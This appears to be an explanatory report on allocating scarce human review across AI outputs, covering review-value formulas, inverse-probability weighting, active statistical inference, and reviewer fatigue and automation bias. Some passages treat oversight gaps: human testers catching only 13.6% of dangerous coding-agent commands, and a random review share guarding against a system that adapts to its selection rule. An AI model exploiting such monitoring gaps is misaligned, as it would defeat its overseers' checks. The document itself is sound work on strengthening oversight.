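A team should consider what its reviewers can do with a wrong answer before adopting this formula. Park and colleagues gave credit only for corrections, but a reviewer who can't work out the right answer may still be able to withhold the wrong one, which can prevent most of the harm. The avoidable loss is then high even though the error is hard to fix. Reviewers who are only allowed to edit should give more weight to fixability.

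The fixability scores were also guesses. When Park and colleagues randomly changed the two ratings behind each score by up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, ranking by review value still left fewer unfixed errors every time. With changes of up to 0.3, it did so 84% of the time.

### Reviewing part of an output

If an output is long, an expert may be able to judge only part of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study which parts to choose when an AI system has already assessed all of them. In the simplest version of their method, the value of a human judgment on aspect j is

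value = βⱼ² × Var(Hⱼ⊥)

Hⱼ⊥ is the part of the human score that the AI's scores don't predict, and its variance measures the uncertainty left once the AI's scores are known. βⱼ measures how strongly that unpredicted part relates to the final outcome. If an AI rates the clarity of every paper too highly by the same amount, subtracting that amount corrects its scores, so asking a person about clarity adds nothing. An AI that gives every paper nearly the same score for rigour leaves much more for a person to add.

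Tan and colleagues tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as novelty and the rigour of the claims, and tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave the paper on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Information used (GPT-5-mini) | Average error in the predicted score |
|---|---|
| The AI's own overall score | about 1.87 |
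| The AI's scores on ten aspects, with a fitted correction | about 0.70 |
| Human judgments on ten aspects | 0.481 |
| The AI's scores plus human judgments on three aspects | 0.475 |

Three well-chosen human judgments were therefore about as useful as ten. Simpler ways of choosing them did worse. Picking aspects by their relation to the outcome alone was significantly worse than random choice in 11 of 18 comparisons. When people judged two aspects, picking those where the AI and the human would probably disagree most gave average errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than the proposed rule did. A large disagreement may be a constant bias, which a fixed correction removes.

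The best rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the rigour of the claims, originality and significance. A team with similar documents might therefore need only a fixed checklist, though it would have to use past data to choose the items.

The figures are probably optimistic because Tan and colleagues had no separate human scores for the ten aspects and used a language model to extract them from the same reviews whose overall scores they were predicting. When they predicted other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten. They make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer may have to read the whole paper to judge any part of it.

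The rule never selected ethics. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the extracted scores hardly varied and the formula gave it almost no value. A rare ethical problem could still be a good reason to reject a paper. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations always have a person judge such aspects. In their tests, this took one extra judgment per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

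### A queue of 10,000 outputs

In the following invented example, a team has 10,000 outputs and can review 200 of them. Reviewers notice 80% of the errors they see, and all reviews take the same time. Losses are in arbitrary units:

| Group | Outputs | Error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss avoided per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.004 |
| Uncertain | 1,500 | 10% | 1 | 0.08 |
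| Disputed | 450 | 20% | 2 | 0.32 |
| High-stakes | 50 | 4% | 100 | 3.2 |

The last column is the error rate times 0.8 times the loss. Without any reviews, the expected loss is 570, of which the 50 high-stakes outputs account for 200. The team could use its 200 reviews in several ways:

| Outputs reviewed | Expected errors caught | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 4.5 | 9 |
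| 200 uncertain | 16 | 16 |
| 200 disputed | 32 | 64 |
| 50 high-stakes and 150 disputed | 25.6 | 208 |

Ranking by expected loss prevents more than three times as much harm as reviewing only disputed outputs, but it catches fewer errors. A manager who judged reviewers by the number of errors they found would therefore push them towards reviewing only disputed outputs.

The table also shows how many reviews the team should pay for. Any reviews beyond the first 200 would go to the remaining disputed outputs, and each would avoid a loss of 0.32. After 500 reviews, only uncertain and routine outputs would remain, and the next review would avoid a loss of only 0.08. If a review costs 0.1, the team should therefore pay for 500 reviews.

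High-stakes outputs might still come first even if they take longer to review. Suppose the budget is 20 hours, a disputed output takes six minutes to review and a high-stakes one takes half an hour. Reviewing high-stakes outputs then avoids a loss of 6.4 an hour, compared with 3.2 for disputed ones. The team should spend all 20 hours on 40 high-stakes outputs, which avoids a loss of 128, rather than on 200 disputed ones, which avoids 64.

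### Guessed losses and rare errors

The team would have to guess some of these figures. If review times and detection rates are equal, the high-stakes group comes before the disputed group as long as its error rate times its loss per error is above 0.4, the product for disputed outputs. The table's estimate is 4, so either figure alone could be nearly ten times too high without changing the order. If both are too high, smaller overestimates could change it. For example, a true error rate of 1% and a true loss of 30 would give a product of only 0.3.

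In this example, wrongly skipping the high-stakes outputs is worse than needlessly reviewing them. If they contained no errors, reviewing them would waste 50 reviews that could have avoided a loss of 16 in the disputed group. If the team wrongly assumed they were safe and reviewed only disputed outputs, it would avoid a loss of 64 instead of 208. When a group is small and its errors may cause very large losses, it makes sense to review all of it even if the estimates are doubtful.

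Evidence that a group is safe accumulates slowly. Lonkar shows that the upper limit on an error rate stays above zero even after a check finds no errors. If n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the highest error rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 50 correct high-stakes outputs, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. The disputed group would take priority if the rate were below 0.4%, but the team would need about 750 correct outputs in a row to be confident of that. At 50 high-stakes outputs per period, that would take 15 periods, even if reviewers never missed an error.

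Rare disasters among routine outputs are harder to handle. Suppose somebody suggests that one routine output in 10,000 could cause a loss of 10,000. At a detection rate of 80%, this possibility alone would make each routine review worth 0.8, more than a review of a disputed output. The team would then move 150 reviews from disputed outputs to routine ones, although together those reviews would have only about a 1.2% chance of catching such an error. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 correct outputs.

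The team can't use the expected-loss formula to decide whether to believe such a guess. It would usually be more useful to ask what would make so large a loss possible, such as permission to delete data or send money. A program may be able to find the outputs with those permissions without judging whether they are correct. The team could then move those outputs into the high-stakes group, or remove the permissions, instead of searching all 8,000 routine outputs.

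### Learning which tasks need more checking

A team can also improve its estimates as it spends the budget. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider an organisation that uses AI for many tasks but does not know on which tasks the AI is reliable. For each task, the organisation combines many AI predictions with a few human answers to get an accurate average, such as the average answer to a survey question.

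Let A be the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With n human answers, the uncertainty of the estimated average, measured by its variance, is A/n. One more answer reduces it by about A/n², so each answer is worth less than the one before. The best allocation makes the next unit of spending equally valuable on every task, which gives

n ∝ √(w × A / c)

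where w is the importance of the task and c is the cost of an answer. A task with four times as much remaining variation should get twice as many answers. Catching errors works differently. In the queue above, the hundredth disputed output is worth as much to review as the first, so the team should finish one group before starting the next. A team that wants to measure accuracy should spread its reviews more widely.

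The allocation formula requires A, which the organisation doesn't know in advance. Ye and colleagues' method starts with a few human answers for every task, then repeatedly picks the task where one more answer seems most valuable, using a deliberately high estimate of A. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as answers come in, so the method assumes a higher A for a task with few answers than those answers alone suggest.

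They tested it on 68 survey questions with more than 2,000 American respondents, using GPT-4o to predict each person's answers. The predictions were no help on 38% of the questions. With a budget of 1,000 human answers, the methods compared as follows:

| Way of allocating answers | Error above the best possible allocation |
|---|---|
| Proposed method | 3.9% |
| Equal numbers for every question | 10.6% |
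| Pilot study with 30% of the budget left after the first few answers, then a fixed plan | 19.7% |
| Always the question that currently looks most valuable, with no margin | 127.6% |

Error here is the total variance of the estimates, calculated from each question's true A. With budgets of 500 to 2,000 answers, the proposed method's error was 2% to 6% above that of the best possible allocation, while collecting the same number of answers for every question gave an error 10% to 12% above it. The pilot study did badly because it collected only about six answers per question, too few to show which questions were difficult.

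When Ye and colleagues rescaled the data so that all questions were equally difficult, the best allocation was to give each question the same number of human answers, and their method, which has to learn the allocation, did 1.9% worse. The method's advantage over equal numbers grew when questions differed in importance. In the most uneven case, equal numbers did 27.9% worse than the best allocation, while their method did 4.2% worse. Ye and colleagues suggest using the method only with at least about ten tasks and ten human answers per task.

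The method with no margin failed because it sometimes underestimated a question's difficulty from its first few answers, stopped asking about it, and so never corrected the estimate. A team that ranks outputs by expected loss could make the same mistake with the high-stakes group in the queue. If the group's error rate is 4% and reviewers detect 80% of errors, a review of all 50 outputs would find no errors in about one period in five. If the team then set its estimate of the group's error rate to zero, it would stop reviewing those outputs and have no way to discover that the estimate was wrong.

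## Can selective review still measure how often the system errs?

Selective review can measure a system's error rate if every output has a known, nonzero chance of reaching a reviewer. A rule that ranks the outputs and sends reviewers only the top of the list doesn't meet this condition. Reviewers find errors in the outputs they receive, but nobody can calculate from those errors how many remain among the outputs that had no chance of review.

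### Three error rates from one queue

Suppose a checker model flags 1,000 of a system's 10,000 outputs. Reviewers read random samples of 150 flagged outputs and 50 unflagged ones, and find 30 errors in the first sample and one in the second. Applying each sample's error rate to its whole group gives the best estimate of the system's error rate from these reviews, 3.8%. Dividing the errors found by the outputs reviewed would give 31/200, or 15.5%, and assuming that all the unread outputs are correct would give 31/10,000, or 0.3%.

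The 15.5% figure is affected by selection bias because the reviewed outputs differ systematically from the queue as a whole. Flagged outputs make up three quarters of the reviewed outputs but only a tenth of the queue.

Selection bias can also create false trends. Suppose the team installs a better checker, and 30% of the outputs it flags are wrong instead of 20%. If the system makes as many errors as before and the reviewers keep the same split, the error rate among reviewed outputs rises from 15.5% to about 23%, and a manager watching that figure would think the system had got worse.

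### Weighting by inclusion probability

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this bias. It counts each reviewed item as 1/π items, where π is its inclusion probability, the chance that the item is selected for review:

estimated errors = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed outputs that were wrong

A wrong output with a one-in-ten chance of review enters this sum one time in ten and counts as ten when it does, so it contributes one on average. Every other wrong output also contributes one on average, whatever the selection rule, as long as its chance of review is above zero.

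In the example, a flagged output had a 150/1,000 chance of review, so it counts as 6.67 outputs. An unflagged one had a 50/9,000 chance, so it counts as 180:

30 × 6.67 + 1 × 180 = 200 + 180 = 380 errors, or 3.8%

The weights also change the estimate of how many errors the checker catches. With them, it flagged an estimated 200 of 380 errors, or 53%. The unweighted figure is misleadingly high at 97%, because the checker had flagged 30 of the 31 errors that reviewers found.

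Nearly half of the estimate depends on a single finding:

| Errors found in 50 unflagged outputs | Estimated errors in the queue | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 380 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 560 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 740 | 7.4% |

If exactly 2% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, 50 reviews will find no errors 36% of the time, one error 37% of the time, and two or more the rest of the time. Finding one error in 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.6% for the true error rate, so the 9,000 unflagged outputs could contain anywhere from about five to 960 errors.

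### How many reviews should be random?

A team can reduce this uncertainty by moving reviews from flagged outputs to unflagged ones, but it will then catch fewer errors. The table assumes that 20% of flagged outputs and 2% of unflagged ones are wrong. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, in percentage points:

| Use of 200 reviews | Expected errors found | Standard error of the estimated rate |
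|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged | 40 | No estimate possible |
| 150 flagged, 50 unflagged | 31 | 1.8 |
| 50 flagged, 150 unflagged | 13 | 1.2 |
| 200 from the whole queue at random | 8 | 1.4 |

The split in the example measures the error rate less precisely than ignoring the flags would. Reversing the split gives close to the best precision available from 200 reviews but finds fewer than half as many errors. If the main purpose is to stop bad outputs, it probably makes sense to keep the original split and combine the results from several periods. After 12 periods, the standard error of the average rate would be about 0.5 points, but the average would hide any change in the system during that time.

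The simplest way to give every output a known chance of review is to spend part of the review budget on outputs drawn at random, whatever their scores. This random share also offers some protection against a system that adapts to the selection rule. If 50 of the 200 reviews are random, each of the 10,000 outputs has at least a 1 in 200 chance of review, so no single error found can count as more than 200 errors in the estimate.

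The team has to record each item's inclusion probability when it makes the selection. If reviewers skip difficult items or pick the ones they find interesting, the recorded probabilities and the weights based on them are wrong.

### The rule of three

A random sample that contains no errors still gives an upper limit on the error rate. Lonkar's limit for the high-stakes outputs came from the following calculation. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the chance that n random reviews find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

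(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, it takes about 300 random reviews without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

If all 50 unflagged outputs in the example had been correct, the weighted estimate for that group would be zero, but the limit of almost 6% would still allow more than 500 errors. The limit applies only to the group from which the team drew its sample. Fifty correct outputs from routine correspondence, for instance, would give no limit for contracts.

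### Training a model on selected records

ActiveClean, a data-cleaning system that Krishnan and colleagues tested on corporate donations to medical researchers, uses the same weights to train a model. It is designed to produce a model close to the one a fully cleaned data set would give, while an analyst cleans only a small, deliberately chosen part of the data.

Retraining on a mixture of cleaned and dirty records can go wrong. In an invented example with five records, the true values of x and y are equal, running from 1 to 5, but a fault has added 10 to every x. A line fitted to the faulty records is in the wrong place but has the correct slope of 1. If an analyst then corrects only the two records with the highest y, the points become (11, 1), (12, 2), (13, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and the fitted line slopes downwards. Krishnan and colleagues illustrate the same reversal and relate it to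 Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups produces a trend that none of them has.

Training only on the cleaned records avoids the mixture, but a small sample can give an equally bad line, and rare kinds of error may not appear in it. ActiveClean instead makes small adjustments to the model trained on the dirty data. Every uncleaned record has a probability of selection, higher for records that are likely to change the model. After the analyst cleans a batch, the program calculates each record's gradient, which measures how changing the model's parameters would change its error on that record. It then adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, using a gradient that combines the records cleaned earlier with the new batch:

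gradient = (share already cleaned) × (their average gradient) + (share not yet cleaned) × (average gradient in the new batch, with each record weighted by 1/p)

Here p is the probability that the record is selected. Without the weights, influential records would count too much, because they have large gradients and also appear in the batches more often.

Ideally, a record's selection probability p would be proportional to the size of its gradient after cleaning, but nobody knows the clean value until the analyst supplies it. ActiveClean estimates it from the dirty value and the analyst's average changes to other records. A poor estimate slows progress but doesn't bias the result, as long as every record's probability is above zero. For models whose training has a single best solution, such as linear and logistic regression, ActiveClean guarantees that more cleaning will, on average, bring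 the model closer to the fully cleaned one. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks.

The donation records were a hard test because their errors were systematic. Disallowed donations were more likely to have the wrong status. Large drug companies made more disallowed donations, and their names were more often inconsistent. Full cleaning raised the share of disallowed donations that the model caught from 66% to 97%, and ActiveClean reached 92% after the analyst examined 10,000 of the 250,000 records. With 10% of the full cleaning effort, ActiveClean came within 1% of the accuracy of a model trained on fully cleaned data. Retraining on a mix of corrected and uncorrected records was almost completely ineffective.

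Krishnan and colleagues simulated the analyst by looking up values they had cleaned beforehand, so every correction was right. In their tests with artificial errors, training only on the cleaned records did better than starting from a model trained on the dirty data once about 45% of the records in one data set, or nearly 60% in another, were corrupt.

### Records that ActiveClean never draws

ActiveClean has an optional detector that saves the analyst from reading correct records. The simpler form checks each record against rules and treats the ones that pass as clean. The other form is a classifier trained on the analyst's earlier corrections, which removes records it classifies as clean using a 90% probability threshold.

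The removed records have no chance of selection, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors the detector misses. One rule for the donation data required the status to be either "allowed" or "disallowed". A disallowed donation marked "allowed" satisfies that rule, and if no other rule catches the error, the record stays in the data that ActiveClean treats as clean.

The detector can still be worth using, because it helped when errors followed a pattern the classifier could learn. The benefit disappeared when Krishnan and colleagues made about half of the corruption random, and when more of it was random, ActiveClean worked better without the detector.

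A checker that automatically releases AI outputs creates the same gap. A team can close it by also reviewing some of the released outputs, like the 50 unflagged ones in the example.

### Adding the model's predictions

Inverse-probability weighting ignores what a model predicts about the outputs nobody reviewed. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use those predictions as well. Their estimate of an average, such as an error rate, is

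estimate = (1/n) Σ [fᵢ + ξᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ]

For an AI error rate, fᵢ could be the checker's probability that output i is wrong, and Yᵢ is the reviewer's verdict, 1 for wrong and 0 for correct. ξᵢ is 1 if somebody reviewed the output and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the predictions for all n outputs, then uses the reviewed outputs to correct the total. The resulting estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad.

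Good predictions reduce how much a single finding changes the estimate. With plain weighting, an error in an output that had a 1-in-180 chance of review adds 180 to the estimated number of errors. If the estimate starts from the checker's predictions, and the checker gave that output a 40% chance of being wrong, the total already includes 0.4 for it, and finding the error adds only 0.6 × 180 = 108. If the output turns out to be correct, the estimate falls by 0.4 × 180 = 72.

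The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = (1/n) × (Var(Y) + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))

The last term is large when the prediction is badly wrong for an item with a small chance of review. For a given budget, the variance is lowest when each item's chance of review, π, is proportional to the square root of its expected squared prediction error.

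For yes/no questions, Zrnic and Candès make π proportional to the chance that the predicted answer is wrong. This favours uncertain items more strongly than their own theory recommends. Compare two yes/no predictions with a 25% and a 1% chance of being wrong. The square-root formula would make the first item five times as likely to be selected, but the practical rule makes it 25 times as likely. They counter this by mixing in random selection:

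π = (1 − τ) × (uncertainty-based probability) + τ × (budget / n)

Here τ is in effect the random share. They tune it on past data if they have any, and set it to one half when they update the model as labels arrive.

### Labels saved

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three kinds of data. The first was a Pew Research Center survey about the messages that Joe Biden and Donald Trump gave after the 2020 election, where a model predicted each respondent's approval from age, education, party and similar facts. The second was Californian census data, which they used to study the relationship between age and income. The third was protein data, where AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure helped them measure how a chemical modification relates to disordered regions in proteins.

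The table gives the approximate share of labels saved at equal precision. The first comparison is with a random sample that ignores the model, and the second is with random selection that uses the same predictions:

| Quantity | Saved against a plain random sample | Saved against random selection with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messages | over 85% | 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messages | over 70% | 25% |
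| Age and income | 80% | over 60% |
| Protein modification and disorder | over 75% | 20–25% |

In the survey and protein tests, most of the reduction in sample size came from the predictions. For estimating Biden's approval, a random sample of 1,000 people would give about the same precision as 200 randomly selected people combined with predictions, or 150 people selected by uncertainty. Selecting by uncertainty contributed more in the census test, where the corresponding figures are roughly 1,000, 500 and 200.

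A poor model could make uncertainty-based selection worse than random selection, as happened when Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten responses. Updating the model after every 100 new responses solved the problem, and uncertainty-based selection then needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than random selection.

The savings for AI error rates may be smaller, because errors are often rare and hard for checkers to predict. In the queue of 10,000 outputs, suppose the only prediction available for each output is the average error rate of its group, flagged or unflagged. Using that prediction with random selection would save about 8% of the reviews, and combining it with the best split of reviews between the two groups would save about 25%. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which used several AI readers to classify administrative text, also found little gain from the predictor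 under its sampling design, although its active selection did better than sampling items by their dollar value.

### Using a language model's stated confidence

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text labelled by GPT-4o. They asked GPT-4o for each label and then for the probability that the label was correct. As human labels came in, they trained a second model to predict GPT-4o's errors from its stated confidence, and selected more of the texts where the second model predicted large errors. This corrects for confidence that is consistently too high or too low.

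They estimated five quantities and measured the gain in effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the language model. A gain of 30% means that 500 human labels are worth 650. They also tested 90% confidence intervals based on GPT-4o's labels alone, which should contain the right value about 90% of the time:

| Quantity | Gain, selected by confidence | Gain, random selection | GPT-4o-only intervals containing the right value |
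|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and headlines' stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

Confidence-based selection produced gains in all five cases, and it needed at least 25% fewer human labels to reach a given precision. Part of its advantage over random selection may come from an adjustment that the random method lacked. The confidence-based method multiplies GPT-4o's labels by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, so it can largely ignore labels that don't help.

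High average agreement with people does not guarantee a correct estimate. GPT-4o agreed with people more on the global warming headlines than on the other texts, but using its labels alone gave a link in the wrong direction. Similarly, a checker that usually agrees with experts could be wrong about whether one kind of output fails more often than another.

### Very small inclusion probabilities

An estimate can be right on average and still be useless. Suppose a team reviews 150 of 1,000 flagged outputs and finds 30 errors, which correctly implies 200 errors among all the flagged outputs. The team also reviews one random output from the other 9,000, of which 180 are wrong. That output has a 98% chance of being correct, in which case the team estimates 200 errors in total. If it is wrong, the team estimates 9,200. The average estimate is 380, which is the true total, but neither possible estimate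 is close to it.

Overconfident models can create this problem by giving some items hardly any chance of review. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, reused GPT-4o's labels and confidence scores and selected texts in direct proportion to one minus the stated confidence. The resulting intervals were often wide. Their remedy is to choose a point between uncertainty-based and random selection:

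π ∝ (uncertainty-based probability)^(1 − ρ) × (uniform probability)^ρ

The rule selects items entirely by uncertainty at ρ = 0 and at random at ρ = 1. If one item is 100 times as likely to be selected as another at ρ = 0, it is 10 times as likely at ρ = 0.5. A program picks the ρ that minimises the expected variance while allowing for mistakes in its estimates of the model's errors. An item with zero probability at ρ = 0 stays at zero for any ρ below 1, so a team would first need to give every item some chance of selection.

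On the Pew survey, the census data and three text-labelling tasks, this method was essentially never worse than either random or uncertainty-based selection, and was sometimes much better than both. The method stayed close to random selection when Li and colleagues had few labels for learning where the model erred, and relied more on uncertainty as labels accumulated. They caution that the method is sensitive to how much error the program allows for.

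Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, replace the fixed relationship between uncertainty and inclusion probability with a smooth curve, fitted to the data, that should give the most precise estimate of the quantity the researchers want. One test used 19,596 chest X-ray cases to estimate the difference between patients under 40 and older patients in the odds of having an enlarged heart. Only about a fifth of the cases came from the younger group. With labels for 10% to 20% of the cases, the effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels, higher than for random or uncertainty-based selection. An AI team could use the same approach to compare error rates between a small group of users and a large one. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend the range of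 quantities further, to statistics calculated from pairs or larger sets of items.

With all these methods, a misleading model can greatly increase the number of human labels needed for a precise estimate. The estimate is still right on average if every output's probability of being selected for review is known and above zero. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which studies language models that label online comments, proves this even for scores chosen to mislead with full knowledge of the right answers. The proof requires the scores to be independent of the random draw that decides which comments people check.

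### Wrong verdicts

The weights correct for which outputs reviewers see, but not for wrong verdicts. Let d again be the reviewers' detection rate, and let a be the share of correct outputs that they call wrong. Then

measured rate = d × (true rate) + a × (1 − true rate)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and solves it for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − a) / (d − a)

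*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the corresponding two rates for an AI judge and combines a small set of expert labels with a much larger set that only the judge labelled.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs, 50 reviews of unflagged outputs will produce one false error on average, which counts as 180 errors after weighting. The team would get the estimate of 3.8% even if every unflagged output were correct. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a measured rate of 2% implies a true rate of about 1.3%, or 114 errors among the 9,000 instead of 180. To make this correction, the team has to measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

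Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, the estimated total depended on which reader's labels were treated as correct. Active selection beat sampling by dollar value in every case, though by varying amounts.

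## What changes when reviewers tire, disagree or miss errors?

When reviewers make mistakes, a selection rule can waste the review budget on repeated checks, and sending reviewers more outputs may let more errors through. Most data-cleaning experiments can't reveal either problem because their simulated reviewers are always right. People who review AI systems are much less reliable. In one test of coding agents, human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands.

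### How a selection rule gets stuck

If labels can be wrong, it makes sense to let the rule request a second label for an item. But *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) showed that uncertainty sampling can then request labels for the same item forever. Suppose a classifier is least sure about a photograph that somebody has already labelled "cat". The rule requests another label, and the second person also says "cat". The majority label hasn't changed, so retraining produces the same classifier, and the rule selects the same photograph again.

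The loop arises because the rule depends only on the classifier's uncertainty. Ten people may have agreed that the photograph shows a cat, so its label is hardly in doubt, but the image can still lie close to the classifier's boundary between cats and dogs.

A rule that picks the label expected to reduce the classifier's errors most can also get stuck. Labeling any new item may seem likely to make the classifier slightly worse in the short run, while relabeling an old item would change nothing, so the rule keeps picking old items.

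Lin and colleagues propose impact sampling, which chooses the item whose next label could most change the model. For each item, the method trains one classifier as if the next label were "cat" and another as if it were "dog", then counts how many predictions would change. If an item has ten labels and a majority agree, an eleventh can't change the majority, so the method chooses other items.

In this simple form, the method would also leave some mistakes in place. If two people have wrongly said "cat", a third label can't change the majority, so its impact is zero. The program therefore calculates the impact of reversing the majority and divides it by the number of labels needed. If a reversal would take three labels and change 6% of the predictions, each label's impact counts as 2%.

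In simulations where a quarter of the labels were wrong, impact sampling produced significantly more accurate classifiers than uncertainty sampling without relabelling. With labels from real people, it did significantly better at recognising sentences that state where somebody was born, but its advantage in classifying galaxies was not significant. But it took more than seven hours to choose 1,000 sentences, or about 26 seconds each, which is roughly how long a person would need to label one.

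### When a second opinion is worth having

A team reviewing AI outputs usually has a simpler decision to make than how to train a classifier, but here too a second review is worthwhile only if it could change what the team does.

In this invented example, reviewers notice 80% of errors, wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs, and make their mistakes independently. As in the earlier example, releasing a wrong output costs $100 and withholding a correct one costs $20, so the team should withhold an output if it has more than about a 17% chance of being wrong.

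| Chance of error before review | First verdict | Chance of error after it | Chance if a second reviewer disagrees | Effect of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Correct | 2.3% | 27% | The team withholds the output |
| 10% | Wrong | 64% | 27% | None |
| 2% | Correct | 0.4% | 6.4% | None |
| 2% | Wrong | 25% | 6.4% | The team releases the output |

The team should seek second opinions on approvals of riskier outputs and on rejections of safer ones. Double-checking every rejection would waste reviews on the riskier outputs and miss the approvals where another look could help.

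Considering only the next review can mislead here too. If a reviewer rejects an output that had a 10% chance of error before the review, one opposing verdict would not change the team's decision, but two would lower the chance to about 7% and the team would release the output. Whether the two extra reviews are worthwhile depends on their cost.

Extra opinions help most when reviewers are moderately accurate. Taking the majority vote of three independent, equally accurate reviewers raises accuracy from 55% to 57%, from 75% to 84%, or from 95% to 99%. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found a similar pattern when they trained classifiers on simulated labels. They also found that as the budget grew, labelling new items once each eventually beat relabelling, because a classifier can learn to ignore scattered mistakes. But a customer who receives a wrong answer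 isn't helped by the correct answers other customers receive.

More votes may not settle a disagreement about standards. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and judge the 125 coding-agent actions in the approval test. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious persona rated 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. People might agree more or less than these personas did. But if reviewers understand a command the same way and differ over how much risk to accept, a third vote only adds another opinion on that, so the organisation has to decide how much is acceptable and write it down.

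### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running most commands. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the comparison to justify making automatic approval the default. People also give an approval prompt less thought than a formal review. Still, the testers' detection rate is far below the 80% assumed in the earlier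 examples. At 13.6%, the 27-minute check of an AI's draft would be worthwhile only if about a third of drafts contained an error, compared with 5.6% at a detection rate of 80%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, though plans may also need changing more often.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

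People are more likely to overlook something that seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect also occurs when people compare faces. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when half were.

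Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it occurs among radiologists and airport screeners and has proved hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target. Errors may be similarly rare in the outputs of many AI systems.

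A good selection rule should help, because it gives reviewers a higher share of wrong outputs. But it can also make the random share less reliable. In the queue of 10,000 outputs from the section on error rates, 20% of flagged outputs and 2% of unflagged ones were wrong, so reviewers who read the unflagged outputs in a separate batch will see few errors and may miss more of them. If they notice only half the errors and never reject a correct output, finding one error in 50 implies about 360 errors among the 9,000 unflagged outputs, twice the uncorrected estimate. Mixing the two groups and hiding the flags is probably better.

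When errors are rare, a majority vote can fail to reduce the share that reviewers miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed 51.1% of the targets on average when 10% of items contained one, and combining more judgments did not lower the miss rate. That is expected, because if three independent reviewers each miss 51.1% of errors, their majority vote misses about 52%. Withholding an output whenever any of the three rejects it would reduce the misses to 13%, but it would also withhold 14% of correct outputs if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them.

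### Accepting the AI's answer

Reviewers who start with the AI's answer in front of them can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's answer despite evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but when they happened, the estimates were further from the truth under time pressure than without it.

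The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all the assessments. Those assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed more than about 7% of its wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured a rate of 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

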